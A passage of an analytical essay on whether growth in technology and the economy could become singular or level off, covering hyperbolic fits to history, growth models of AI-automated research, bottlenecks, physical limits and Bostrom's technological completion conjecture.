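|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 225,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times |
| A next mode, if the pattern holds | 3 weeks to 3 months | 60 to 250 times |

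Hanson's forecast has changed over time. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By the end of 2000, he was writing of a doubling time of days and a transition in the next century. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects the economy to start doubling every month or faster within a century or so, with the transition taking less than five years. These changes are understandable because the forecast depends on only two earlier transitions. A sum of four exponentials also requires fitting eight numbers, a starting size and a growth rate for each exponential. Hanson acknowledges that the data for the forager and early farming eras are poor.

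His forecast stays finite only because he stops after one more mode. In his fit, each mode multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. If every mode lasted eight doublings, a 256-fold increase, industry would last 120 years at 15 years per doubling. The next mode would last about 14 months and the one after that about four days, so infinitely many further modes would fit into the first 15 months after industry. An endless sequence of modes would therefore also reach infinite output in a finite time, and nothing in the fit would end the sequence.

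Recent growth is awkward for both accounts. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took:

| Doubling ended in | Approximate length in years |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |
| not yet complete when the post appeared | more than 20 |

The doubling time has grown longer since 1975. This fits neither hyperbolic growth, which requires ever shorter doubling times, nor Hanson's view that the industrial mode was still accelerating toward a doubling time of about six years. The steady fall in doubling time from 1570 to 1900 looks more like gradual acceleration than a jump between two constant rates, though Hanson's smoother version of the industrial transition is consistent with it.

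More elaborate statistics may not settle the matter. A contributor to the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity* pointed out that if a model is just a curve plus an unspecified error, any curve fits the data. The contributor, who had published a mathematical model of long-run growth, also doubted that sophisticated methods reveal much more than verbal argument when the data are so bad.

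### Kurzweil's succession of S-curves

Kurzweil calls his succession of S-curves the "law of accelerating returns". He expects each curve to be steeper than the last because each technology builds on the ones before it, as Fisher and Severini explain in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). He began with computer hardware and extended the law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. He also extends it forwards and predicts the singularity in the mid-2040s.

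The historian Henry Adams had extrapolated in this way before him. According to Fisher and Severini, Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled and applied it to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

A succession of S-curves can hide a ceiling. Suppose four technologies have followed one another without a gap, each improving a thousandfold before it flattened. The record would show steady growth through 12 orders of magnitude whether a fifth technology was about to take over or no fifth technology was possible. History can show that successors have appeared before, but expecting another requires a candidate and some reason to think it would work, which is why Solomonoff trusted his own extrapolation for only a few orders of magnitude.

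At the recent pace of improvement, the present type of transistor would reach Ho and colleagues' estimated efficiency limit in the mid-2040s, about when Kurzweil predicts the singularity. Any growth in computing efficiency after the singularity would therefore depend on a successor to that transistor, and the earlier S-curves don't show whether engineers can build one.

### A singularity that marks a slowdown

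The Russian researchers Leonid Grinin and Andrey Korotayev also find a hyperbolic acceleration, but they interpret the date of infinity as the point where acceleration ends. Korotayev explained their 2020 study in an interview, Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*. They divide history since about 40,000 BCE into four cycles of production:

| Cycle | Length in years |
|---|---|
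| Hunter-gatherer | 30,000 |
| Agrarian and trade | 9,400 |
| Commercial and industrial | 525 |
| Cyber, from 1955 | 135 to 160 (forecast) |

Each cycle has six phases whose relative lengths stay the same from cycle to cycle, so the dates of the later phases of the present cycle can be calculated from its early ones. Korotayev puts the first singular date in 2018 and says growth has been slowing since. He expects a new acceleration to begin around 2030, driven by medicine, robotics, computing and related fields, and to lead to a second singular date in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. After that he expects a long deceleration, with fewer discoveries in the 22nd century than in the 21st and fewer still in the 23rd.

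Reading the singular date as a turning point is sensible, because world population behaved that way. The specific dates are much less well supported. Only three of the four cycles are complete, and they do not shrink at a regular rate. The second was about a third as long as the first, and the third was one-eighteenth as long as the second. Where each phase begins is also a matter of judgment. The theory places one singular date in 2018, a revival around 2030 and another singular date in 2106, so it could fit either a slowdown or an acceleration in the coming decades.

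Two physicists analyzed lists of milestones in evolution and human history. Alexander Panov found that the gaps between major turning points shrink hyperbolically, and he too interpreted the date when they would reach zero as a change of course. Theodore Modis fitted a logistic curve to his list and forecast that major changes would become rarer. The choice of milestones matters more than the difference between their curves.

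### What milestone lists measure

Any count of milestones depends on what qualifies as one. Bostrom's short history of life, which he did not present as fitting any trend, goes straight from the Cambrian period, 542 million years ago, to *Homo habilis*, about 2 million years ago. That selection suits an essay on the future of humanity, but a botanist would want to include the first land plants and the first flowers, which would break up the longest gap in the animal part of the history.

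People also remember recent events in more detail. Suppose a historian lists one event from a year ago, one from 10 years ago, one from 100 years ago, and so on back to a billion years. Moving forward in time, each gap is a tenth as long as the one before. The list therefore shows a perfect hyperbolic acceleration toward the day it was made, whatever actually happened, and a historian who followed the same rule in 1800 would have found a singularity in 1800.

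A singular date close to the date of the study is therefore a warning sign, and Korotayev's first date, 2018, is two years before his paper. Real acceleration would produce the same pattern, so the coincidence doesn't refute his result. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the fit on lists compiled in earlier centuries and see whether the singular date moves with the date of the list. Population and output figures avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's choice of what to include, but the figures for early periods rely on guesswork.

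### Estimating a ceiling before the bend

Forecasters who expect a plateau also have difficulty predicting its level. A logistic curve has three unknowns (the growth rate, the starting level and the ceiling), so three evenly spaced readings are enough to calculate all of them. The table shows this calculation for a curve whose true ceiling is 1,000, first with early readings and then with readings on either side of the bend at 500. Each set is shown with an exact last reading and with one that is 3% off.

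| Readings | Last reading exact | Last reading 3% too low | Last reading 3% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 19.8, 38.8 | 1,000 | about 245 | no ceiling |
| 250, 400, 571 | 1,000 | about 830 | about 1,280 |

Early data can make growth that will level off look like growth toward a singularity. If researchers fit a logistic curve to readings from before the bend in the curve, an error of 3% can cut the calculated ceiling to a quarter of its true value or remove it. That error is small by historical standards, since von Foerster's fit missed its own data by 7%. The ceiling disappears when the limiting term in the logistic equation changes sign, and the curve then goes to infinity less than four periods after the last reading. Yakovenko uses this reversed equation to describe population growth before 1700. Once growth has passed the bend, the same 3% error shifts the calculated ceiling by less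 than 30%.

More readings reduce the problem, but only if the errors are independent and the true curve is logistic. Yakovenko recounts, for example, how the physicist Sergei Kapitza replaced the hyperbola for world population with an S-shaped curve that rises hyperbolically and then flattens. In 1996 Kapitza predicted that the number of people added each year would peak around 2007. He later changed this to 2000, by which time the peak had already passed. His curve levels off at twice the population in the peak year, so an error in dating the peak also produces an error in the predicted ceiling.

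Yakovenko's own solution closely follows the population data from 1700 to 2023, then peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations estimate of 8.3 billion for 2026 is already above that peak, although he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. By the 2060s his curve would be billions below the UN projection. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a finite limit to von Foerster's equation and also gets a reasonable fit. The historical data are therefore compatible with a collapse, a plateau or a much later peak, even though growth began to slow decades ago.

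### When the workers are machines

The acceleration that von Foerster measured depended on a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, and the resulting technology supported more people. The loop broke when prosperity stopped leading to more children. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) argues that this cancelled the singularity, because economic growth no longer produced more researchers. Alexander adds that AI might restore the link by letting money buy researchers directly.

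AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* argues that a human population could not double in much less than 10 to 20 years without radical changes in how many children people have, but that such biological limits may matter less to growth if machines can do people's work. AI Impacts finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the very long acceleration in growth or to the recent stagnation.

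The failure of the 1960 forecast is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, since the part that failed is one that machines would replace. Korotayev's expectation of a slowdown has the same weakness, because he assumes that technical progress will continue to follow population. The long acceleration before 1960 is not strong evidence for an explosion either. It shows that a loop between workers and ideas can overcome diminishing returns for centuries at the levels of technology and research that humans had reached. Whether it can do so from a much higher starting point depends on how quickly research gets harder, which a curve fitted to population does not measure.

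The human record also covers little growth when measured in doublings or orders of magnitude. Between 10,000 BCE and 2023, the population rose from about 4.5 million to about 8 billion, which is fewer than 11 doublings, or just over three orders of magnitude. Forethought's estimate for effective compute in the solar system is 32 orders of magnitude. The historical data therefore cannot show whether there is a ceiling 10 or 20 orders of magnitude above the present level.

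World population growth slowed because birth rates fell, while both sides in the debate of 1960 were arguing about food, space and technology. The growth rate began to fall about three decades before the total dropped below the curve. In a machine economy, the first limit on growth might be chip factories, energy, or experiments that cannot go any faster. If a doubling took a month instead of decades, the time between the first slowdown and a visible gap could be correspondingly short.

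## What economic models and data show

Idea-based models are a standard way for economists to model the loop between workers and ideas that sped up growth before 1960. In these models, output depends on labour, machines and ideas, and researchers produce the ideas. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so a second factory needs its own machines but can use the same recipe as the first. An economy that doubles its labour and machines can therefore double its output with the ideas it already has, and any new ideas raise output further.

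Let *A* be the stock of ideas, measured by how much output an economy gets from given labour and machines, and let *I* be research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the equation

growth rate of *A* = constant × *I*^λ / *A*^φ

The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. *A* grows at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so in the long run it grows λ/φ times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the returns to research, *r*, for the economy as a whole. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at about 0.32 for the US, based on measurements by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, which means research effort has to double about three times for productivity to double once. If research effort grows by 4% a year, productivity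 grows by about 1.3% a year.

If the number of researchers stops growing, productivity keeps rising, but ever more slowly. Even if no work is duplicated, total research to date has to increase almost ninefold for each doubling of productivity. The theory therefore predicts a very long slowdown rather than a plateau if people do the research and their numbers level off.

### When money can buy researchers

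If AI restored the link between output and the number of researchers, companies could turn extra output into research by buying chips and running more AI systems on them. Research effort would then grow with output instead of population.

In a simple version of the model, output equals *AK*^β, where *K* is capital, including the machines that now do the work. Suppose the economy doubles both its capital and its research effort. The extra research eventually multiplies *A* by 1.25 (2 to the power 0.32). If β is 1, doubling capital also doubles output, so output rises 2.5-fold in total. Because output has grown more than the inputs, the economy can fund a larger increase next time, so growth accelerates and output in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. If β is 0.68, output exactly doubles and growth is exponential. If β is 0.5, output rises only 1.8-fold and growth fades. World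 Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives the condition in money terms: growth is explosive if each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect β to be well above 0.68, because a company that can copy every input can copy a whole factory. But if an input such as land is scarce, copying the others brings a less than proportional gain.

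Growth could be very fast even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing needed to match one worker would cost about $15,000, assuming that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second and hardware costs what it did when they wrote. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then grow by more than 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the economy would have to invest all its output to grow that fast. The result therefore depends heavily on the brain's processing speed, which is poorly known, though falling hardware prices reduce the investment needed.

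Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how easily capital can replace labour. Adding machines can sustain growth without technical progress only if machines can replace people easily enough, rather than mainly complementing them. They expect growth to rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year, but they assume that energy will not hold growth back.

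Recent models add links between fields of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which advances in one sector raise research productivity in others, while higher output pays for more research. Feedback loops that would each fade alone can accelerate when combined. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^0.7 and hardware efficiency by 2^0.5. Neither doubles, but their product rises by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3, so the same budget runs more than twice as many AI researchers.

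In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces singular growth within six years. Like other singular growth curves, this one can't describe what happens after the singularity, and the simulation's calibration is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two tasks economists have yet to do: estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback, and measuring the returns to research when growth isn't steady. Existing estimates come largely from decades of fairly steady growth, which is very different from an explosion.

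### Tasks that resist automation

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed how growth could stay moderate even if machines did almost everything. When machines make some tasks very cheap, those tasks shrink as a share of spending, and the tasks that machines can't do take up a growing share, which economists call a Baumol effect. If the remaining tasks are essential, their slow progress limits growth in the whole economy.

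How much the tasks that aren't automated hold output down depends on the *elasticity of substitution*. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the elasticity is the percentage by which its use rises relative to the other's. An elasticity of zero means tasks combine in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. The table applies the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu use. It assumes that automated tasks become practically free and that all labour and other inputs move to the remaining tasks.

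| Share of tasks that machines can't do | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity ⅓ | Elasticity ½ | Elasticity about 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4-fold rise in output | 8-fold | 16-fold | 128-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold | 3,200-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 89-fold | 400-fold | 36,000-fold |

Each figure is a ceiling on output, as long as the share of tasks stays the same and people get no better at them. Growth theory therefore allows a plateau only if some essential tasks are never automated. These might be jobs that customers want a human to do, just as chess fans still prefer to watch human players, or jobs that the law reserves for people. Erdil and Besiroglu think 5 to 10% is a realistic share for work that people would value only if other people did it.

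The share of tasks that are automated may not stay fixed. If the elasticity is ½ and companies automate 5% of the *remaining* tasks each year, output grows by about 11% a year, however few tasks are left. Aghion, Jones and Jones had this kind of outcome in mind, with nearly complete automation but limited growth. If companies instead automate 1% of *all* tasks each year, with the same elasticity, growth starts at 2% a year and doesn't pass 10% until nearly four-fifths of tasks are automated. But going from 2% of tasks remaining to 1% quadruples output in a single year, because the last few tasks limit total output.

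### Falling research productivity and Nordhaus's tests

The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites the finding of Bloom and his co-authors that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Productivity fell by about 6.5% a year, halving about every ten years. By the end of the period, the industry needed 18 times as much research effort to keep up the same pace of improvement.

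Thorstad gives other examples. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew 15% more slowly.

Falling research productivity is still compatible with an explosion, as chips show. Over the same 43 years, research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, in line with Moore's law. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of output, which puts *r* at about 5, far above the borderline of 1. If machines could have done all the chip research, and better chips had supplied proportionally more researchers, progress would have accelerated despite the 18-fold fall in research productivity.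 The same measurements give an *r* of only 0.32 for the whole economy, so whether returns are high enough for an explosion depends on how much of the economy has to improve along with the chips.

In 2021, the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus published seven tests, based on national statistics, of whether information technology was about to set off runaway growth. If it were, he reasoned, productivity growth should be speeding up, for example, and capital should be earning a larger share of national income. The US economy passed two tests and failed five, and he concluded that an economic singularity was not near.

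His tests are good evidence that a gradual approach to a singularity was not already well under way by then, but much weaker evidence about what would follow full automation, since they use data from before AI systems could do much research. Growth could also look ordinary until late in the process. In the example with an elasticity of ½, an economy that had automated half its tasks at a steady 1% a year would be growing by only about 4% a year.

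### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that the main defenders of an intelligence explosion have not supported the growth it requires. They claim that AI systems will raise their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

The philosopher David Chalmers bases that claim on a "proportionality thesis" that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person, helped create the computer, while the average person would have produced nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that the relationship holds through many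 rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

Bostrom models the rate at which AI improves as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of further improvement. In one of his models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad accepts several of Bostrom's examples of possible gains, such as training a system on the entire Library of Congress, but sees no reason why such gains should continue for long. He is right that examples of early gains are weak evidence for growth over many orders of magnitude.

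He also gives five general reasons for doubt: extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, ideas get harder to find, one bottleneck can delay a whole process, physical limits stop growth, and intelligence rises more slowly than the hardware behind it.

Economic models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, as Thorstad acknowledges. He argues that even a small rate of decline adds up over many rounds. But the growth of the artificial workforce adds up too, so the dispute still depends on the size of *r*.

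His example of a bottleneck is an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the steps can run faster and the rest cannot. The whole algorithm can then run at most ten times faster, the same limit the table gives for an elasticity of zero. Such bottlenecks are a serious problem for any claim that growth will be both fast and uninterrupted. They matter less over longer periods, because researchers can look for another algorithm without the slow step, and removing the last bottlenecks brings the largest gains.

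Thorstad points out that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in performance. Some of these gains look small only because of the scale, since chess ratings are logarithmic. The objection is still strong against the view that intelligence rises in proportion to computing, but much weaker against the economic argument, which needs more workers rather than cleverer ones. Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, so output could surge even while the ability of each system levelled off.

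Two replies to recent philosophical critics of the singularity hypothesis concede some points. *Rebooting the singularity* argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is much better supported than a strong one and almost as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could significantly change AI systems' abilities in a short time. Both positions are compatible with growth that stops after a few orders of magnitude. Thorstad's objections make unlimited growth hard to believe, but they don't show that growth would level off early, because they include no estimate of how far it would go before slowing.

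### Why steady growth must end

Robin Hanson and the writer Holden Karnofsky have used a calculation to argue that even ordinary growth cannot last. If output grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, which is less time than people have been farming, it increases by a factor of about 3 × 10^70. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support more than three economies as large as the present one.

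Small changes to the assumptions hardly affect the result. If engineers got a trillion times as much output from each atom, growth at 2% would use up the gain in about 1,400 years. No one could use the whole galaxy within 8,200 years, since light travels less than a tenth of the way across it in that time. If each unit of output needs some minimum amount of matter or energy, output cannot keep growing at a constant percentage rate for that long. The calculation does not rule out slower growth by a civilisation that spreads outwards.

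Economic output measures value, however, and a given amount of value doesn't require a fixed amount of material. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that limits on energy and materials could stop physical growth while GDP continued to rise, for example through trade in online services. He also suggests that machines could become more capable after their numbers stopped growing, just as ecosystems at their environmental limits often develop species that process more information.

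Statisticians usually measure long-run growth by comparing each year's output with the previous year's and multiplying the ratios. A 3 × 10^70-fold rise would therefore mean 8,200 years in a row in which output was worth 2% more than the year before. Whether this is possible depends on what people or machines want, which no law of physics determines.

The answer again depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, here between physical goods and everything else. Suppose physical goods make up a tenth of the economy and their quantity can't increase. With an elasticity of ½, unlimited growth in everything else raises total value at most tenfold, because more music or conversation is a poor substitute for food. With an elasticity above 1, total value can grow without limit. Pueyo warns that even astronomical growth in GDP might not help most people. If food stayed scarce while the virtual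 economy boomed, food could become so expensive that people with a tiny share of total income could not afford to live.

### How fast an automated physical economy could grow

Erdil and Besiroglu agree that physical limits must eventually stop growth, but they think these limits are too distant to prevent an early surge. They point to unused sunlight and to land, since buildings and other urban areas cover only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Computers on Earth could in principle run 10^17 virtual workers, more than ten million for every person alive.

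They therefore think fundamental limits are very unlikely to block explosive growth, and that shortages of land, energy or capital are unlikely to do so. If AI can do nearly all human work, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50%, after weighing all the objections, including regulation.

Their argument is convincing about the start of a surge, but in a surge, growth would reach its limits much sooner. If each unit of output needed as much land as it does now, output could grow about 70-fold. That would take over 200 years at 2% a year but 16 years at 30%. Even a 10,000-fold increase would take 35 years at 30%.

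Explosive growth in physical output would require an *industrial explosion*, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. Before the robots were ready, AI systems might produce the first gains by directing human workers. If better instructions doubled each worker's output, better management tripled each firm's, and former office workers doubled the manual workforce, physical output would rise 12-fold. Growth from this source would then stop, because the number of people is limited.

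Robots would remove that limit. The world's stock of robots last doubled in about six years. Self-copying factories could double faster. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, American manufacturers in 2022 produced value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. By a naive calculation, they could have doubled their buildings and equipment in about two years if they had made nothing else. Better management might cut this to a year or less, although much of that capacity is designed to make other things, such as food.

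Costs usually fall as production grows. In many industries, output has to double between one and ten times for costs to halve, and in the US economy as a whole it has to double about three times. Cheaper robots would multiply faster, but even small machines take some time to build. Fruit flies are a rough guide to the shortest time in which a robot population could double, and rats, which can double in number in about six weeks, are a more cautious one.

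Suppose the world starts with 100,000 humanoid robots, slightly more than manufacturers had built by 2025. If each robot used 100 watts, as a human body does, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 10^14 of them. That is a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. The table shows how long this growth would take if the first doubling took one year and the doubling time halved whenever the cost halved, until it reached a minimum.

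| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Minimum doubling time of six weeks | Minimum doubling time of one week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 3 | 7.7 years | 6.1 years |
| 5 | 10.5 years | 9.8 years |
| Cost never falls | 30 years | 30 years |

Without any minimum, the number of robots in the second row would become infinite after six years. The weakest assumption is that everything robots need becomes cheaper at the same pace. If mines or power stations improved more slowly and nothing could replace them, they would limit how fast everything else could grow. Past economies have usually got around shortages by using less of a resource or switching to another, but none had to do so within a few years.

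The number of robots also grows by a much larger factor than the economy that supports them. A hundred trillion robots at 100 watts each would use about 500 times as much energy as humanity does now. An industrial explosion on Earth could therefore be extremely fast and still end at a fairly modest multiple of present energy use.

### The level and the date of a plateau

Economists have to take the height of a plateau from physics or from a judgement about which tasks machines will never do, and that judgement leaves a huge range of possible heights. Erdil and Besiroglu report that plausible estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States run from 0.45 to 0.87. If 10% of tasks can never be automated, output levels off at about 66 times its starting level with the lowest estimate and almost 50 million times with the highest. These estimates also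 describe today's machines and workers, which may be a poor guide to an economy run by AI.

As in the models of self-improvement, the date when growth levels off depends more on how fast output grows than on how high the ceiling is. At 30% a year, output would reach 66 times its starting level in 16 years and 50 million times in about 67. The second ceiling is about 760,000 times as high as the first but takes only about four times as long to reach. At 2% a year, reaching either ceiling would take 13 times as long, or about 210 years for the first and 890 for the second. Economists can't set a date for value that doesn't depend on physical goods until they know whether it has a ceiling.

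## Whether invention and discovery can be completed

In the economists' models, ideas get harder to find but never run out, because the equations set no limit on the number of ideas. This doesn't settle whether ideas could run out in reality. A civilisation that could already do everything physical law allows would have no new abilities to invent, however much research it did.

### The completion conjecture

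Bostrom defines technology as all the useful information that people can hand on to one another. This includes the knowledge of how to build a tractor, language, double-entry bookkeeping and the rules for running a meeting, but a tractor itself is only a product of technology. His *technological completion conjecture* is that if efforts to develop science and technology "do not effectively cease", someone will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical law and with the limits on materials.

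Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. Where people pour determines which corners fill first, but the whole box eventually fills if they keep pouring. Funding decisions change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones are eventually reached. Researchers reach a neglected capability anyway, either by an indirect route or because general progress makes the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort. He adds that a capability may go unused.

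If he is right, part of the far future is predictable. Engineers can sometimes calculate from known physics what a machine could do, long before anyone can build it. The engineer Eric Drexler called this approach theoretical applied science. Every important capability that engineers find this way would eventually exist if research continued.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even endless effort would never achieve it. Or researchers might never develop some technology that they could, even though research continues elsewhere. Even if the conjecture is true, development could still level off if research stops. Bostrom's example of complete stasis is a very stable political system that monitors and controls its population to preserve the status quo.

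Ordinary difficulty only causes delay, so a permanent obstacle would have to be unusual. Bostrom describes systems so complex and intolerant of errors that nobody could build them by trial and error or from separately tested parts. He doubts that such obstacles could keep civilisation near the human level, because they would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route at once. But the completion conjecture would still fail if even one important capability stayed out of reach.

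The conjecture also gives no dates. Suppose research effort stays constant, the first new capability takes a year, and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. A civilisation would gain 32 capabilities in its first 4.3 billion years and then wait another 4.3 billion for the next. The conjecture would be true, but development would seem to have stopped for nearly all of that time.

### Technological maturity

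EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as one of the places he proposed the idea. The entry's version is stronger than his because it omits his qualifiers "important" and "basic" and covers all capabilities that physical law allows.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) defines technological maturity as having capabilities that give a civilisation "a level of control over nature that is close to the maximum" that could eventually be attained, as quoted in a reader's review on Goodreads. According to Bostrom, human nature would become entirely malleable at that stage. His term for this is "autopotency", the ability to modify oneself and one's own internal states, according to a digest of the book in the newsletter *New Book Summary*. The digest adds that some things would remain impossible even then.

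The definition assumes that control over nature has a maximum. It is also unclear whether "control" means having only the techniques or also the matter and energy to use them on. If techniques are enough, a civilisation confined to one solar system could be mature, but if control includes every star within reach, maturity would take at least as long as travelling to those stars.

### Vinding's optimized futures

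In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, the philosopher Vinding argues that development will plausibly end in an "optimized" future, where technology in key areas such as computing, data storage, materials, travel and precision manufacturing is practically unimprovable. By "plausible" he means perhaps more than 10% likely.

He argues that agents with almost any goal do better if they can pursue it more efficiently, so they have a reason to keep improving their tools as long as the improvements outweigh the effort and resources they take. Human history fits this pattern. Ordinary demand for faster computers, safer transport and cheaper energy drove improvement without anyone having to plan it. Since efficiency has physical limits, continued improvement must eventually reach them.

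If gaining the last 1% of efficiency takes more resources than it will ever save, efficient agents will not pursue it. Vinding allows for this by requiring only *practically* optimal technology. The level at which development stops then depends on the resources needed for further improvement as well as on physics, and it could be far below the physical maximum.

One objection is that unknown physics may permit much more than present theories do. Vinding replies that a civilisation would presumably discover this hidden potential and then use it up too, so the limits would be further away but would still exist. Whether he is right depends on how many such discoveries there are and how much each one adds. If every discovery raises the limit by half as much as the one before, even infinitely many discoveries raise it by only twice the first gain. But if every discovery raises it by the same amount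 and there is always another, no limit is final. Vinding considers the claim that technology has no fundamental limits stronger and less well supported than the claim that it has some. That is a fair judgement of which assumption is safer on present evidence, but it does not prove that limits exist.

He thinks humanity could reach the best possible information-processing technology in "perhaps 250 years at most" if growth continues at its present pace and physicists are largely right about the relevant laws. He cites Lloyd, who also estimated 250 years to reach his "ultimate laptop" at about one doubling every two years. At one doubling a month, that would take 11 years. Since nobody could cool such a machine, the practical limit is lower and steady growth would reach it sooner. But 250 years is an upper limit only if growth stays steady. In the median run of Forethought's simulation, progress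 almost stopped several orders of magnitude below the ceiling.

### Deutsch's case for unbounded knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that science progresses by finding better explanations, which account for the facts and are hard to change while still accounting for them. Solving one problem reveals others that nobody could have stated before. He thinks no explanation is final and that people will always be near the beginning of what there is to know.

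Yet Deutsch agrees with much of the completion conjecture. He holds that any physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. This rules out a possibility Bostrom leaves open, that something could be permitted by physics but too difficult ever to achieve. The main difference is that Bostrom is counting basic capabilities, which may be finite in number, while Deutsch is concerned with explanations. A civilisation could gain every basic capability and still have much left to explain.

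Hutter describes a case in which the discovery of fundamental physics ends but invention continues. He imagines software minds in an isolated virtual world who know exactly which computations produce it. They would already have their theory of everything, but they would still make inventions and art, because knowing the rules of a world doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from them. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but nobody knows the best way to play.

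Mathematics will always have open questions. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can settle every question about whole numbers, provided that a computer could list the axioms. Adding an unprovable truth as a new axiom settles one question but leaves others open.

The *busy beaver* numbers are a concrete example. Among very simple programs that have *n* internal states and start with a blank memory tape, some run forever and the rest eventually stop. The busy beaver number for *n* is the largest number of steps that any of the stopping programs takes. For one to four states the numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five states it is 47,176,870, which an online collaboration proved only in 2024. For six states it is larger than a tower of fifteen tens, each the exponent of the one below. No single program can calculate all the busy beaver numbers.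 If one could, it would be possible to tell whether any given program stops by running it for the busy beaver number of steps, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell this.

AI systems may get through the solvable problems very quickly. *From AGI to ASI* mentions one case in which AI produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Discovery would then be far faster, but no closer to completion.

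### Where capability and knowledge do conflict

The busy beaver numbers also provide a small exception to the strongest form of the completion conjecture. A description of the 750-state program that runs longest before stopping would fit in about two kilobytes, and writing it down would break no physical law. But the usual axioms of mathematics, if they are consistent, can't be used to prove which program it is, and finding out by running the candidates would take more steps than any physical computer could perform. The EA Forum entry's wording seems to cover the ability to write this description and be confident that it is correct. Bostrom's wording probably doesn't, since few people would call that ability important or basic.

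Finite machines are a more serious difficulty for Deutsch. Bostrom points out that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must either settle into one of them or start repeating itself. The repetition is too remote to matter, since a memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10^301 possible states, and going through them all at the top speed of Lloyd's laptop would take about 10^250 seconds. Memory size is a much tighter limit, because only finitely many explanations fit into the memory. By any fixed standard one of them is the best, and after finding it the machine can improve no further without more memory.

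Knowledge can therefore grow without limit only if memory does too. Otherwise, a civilisation would have to discard old knowledge to make room for new, and it could keep learning for a very long time without knowing more in total. Gödel's theorem guarantees that there will always be unanswered questions, but not that anyone will have the means to answer them or care about the answers. If the number of useful facts is finite, as Sandberg suggests it may be, the endless supply of other facts might interest only mathematicians.

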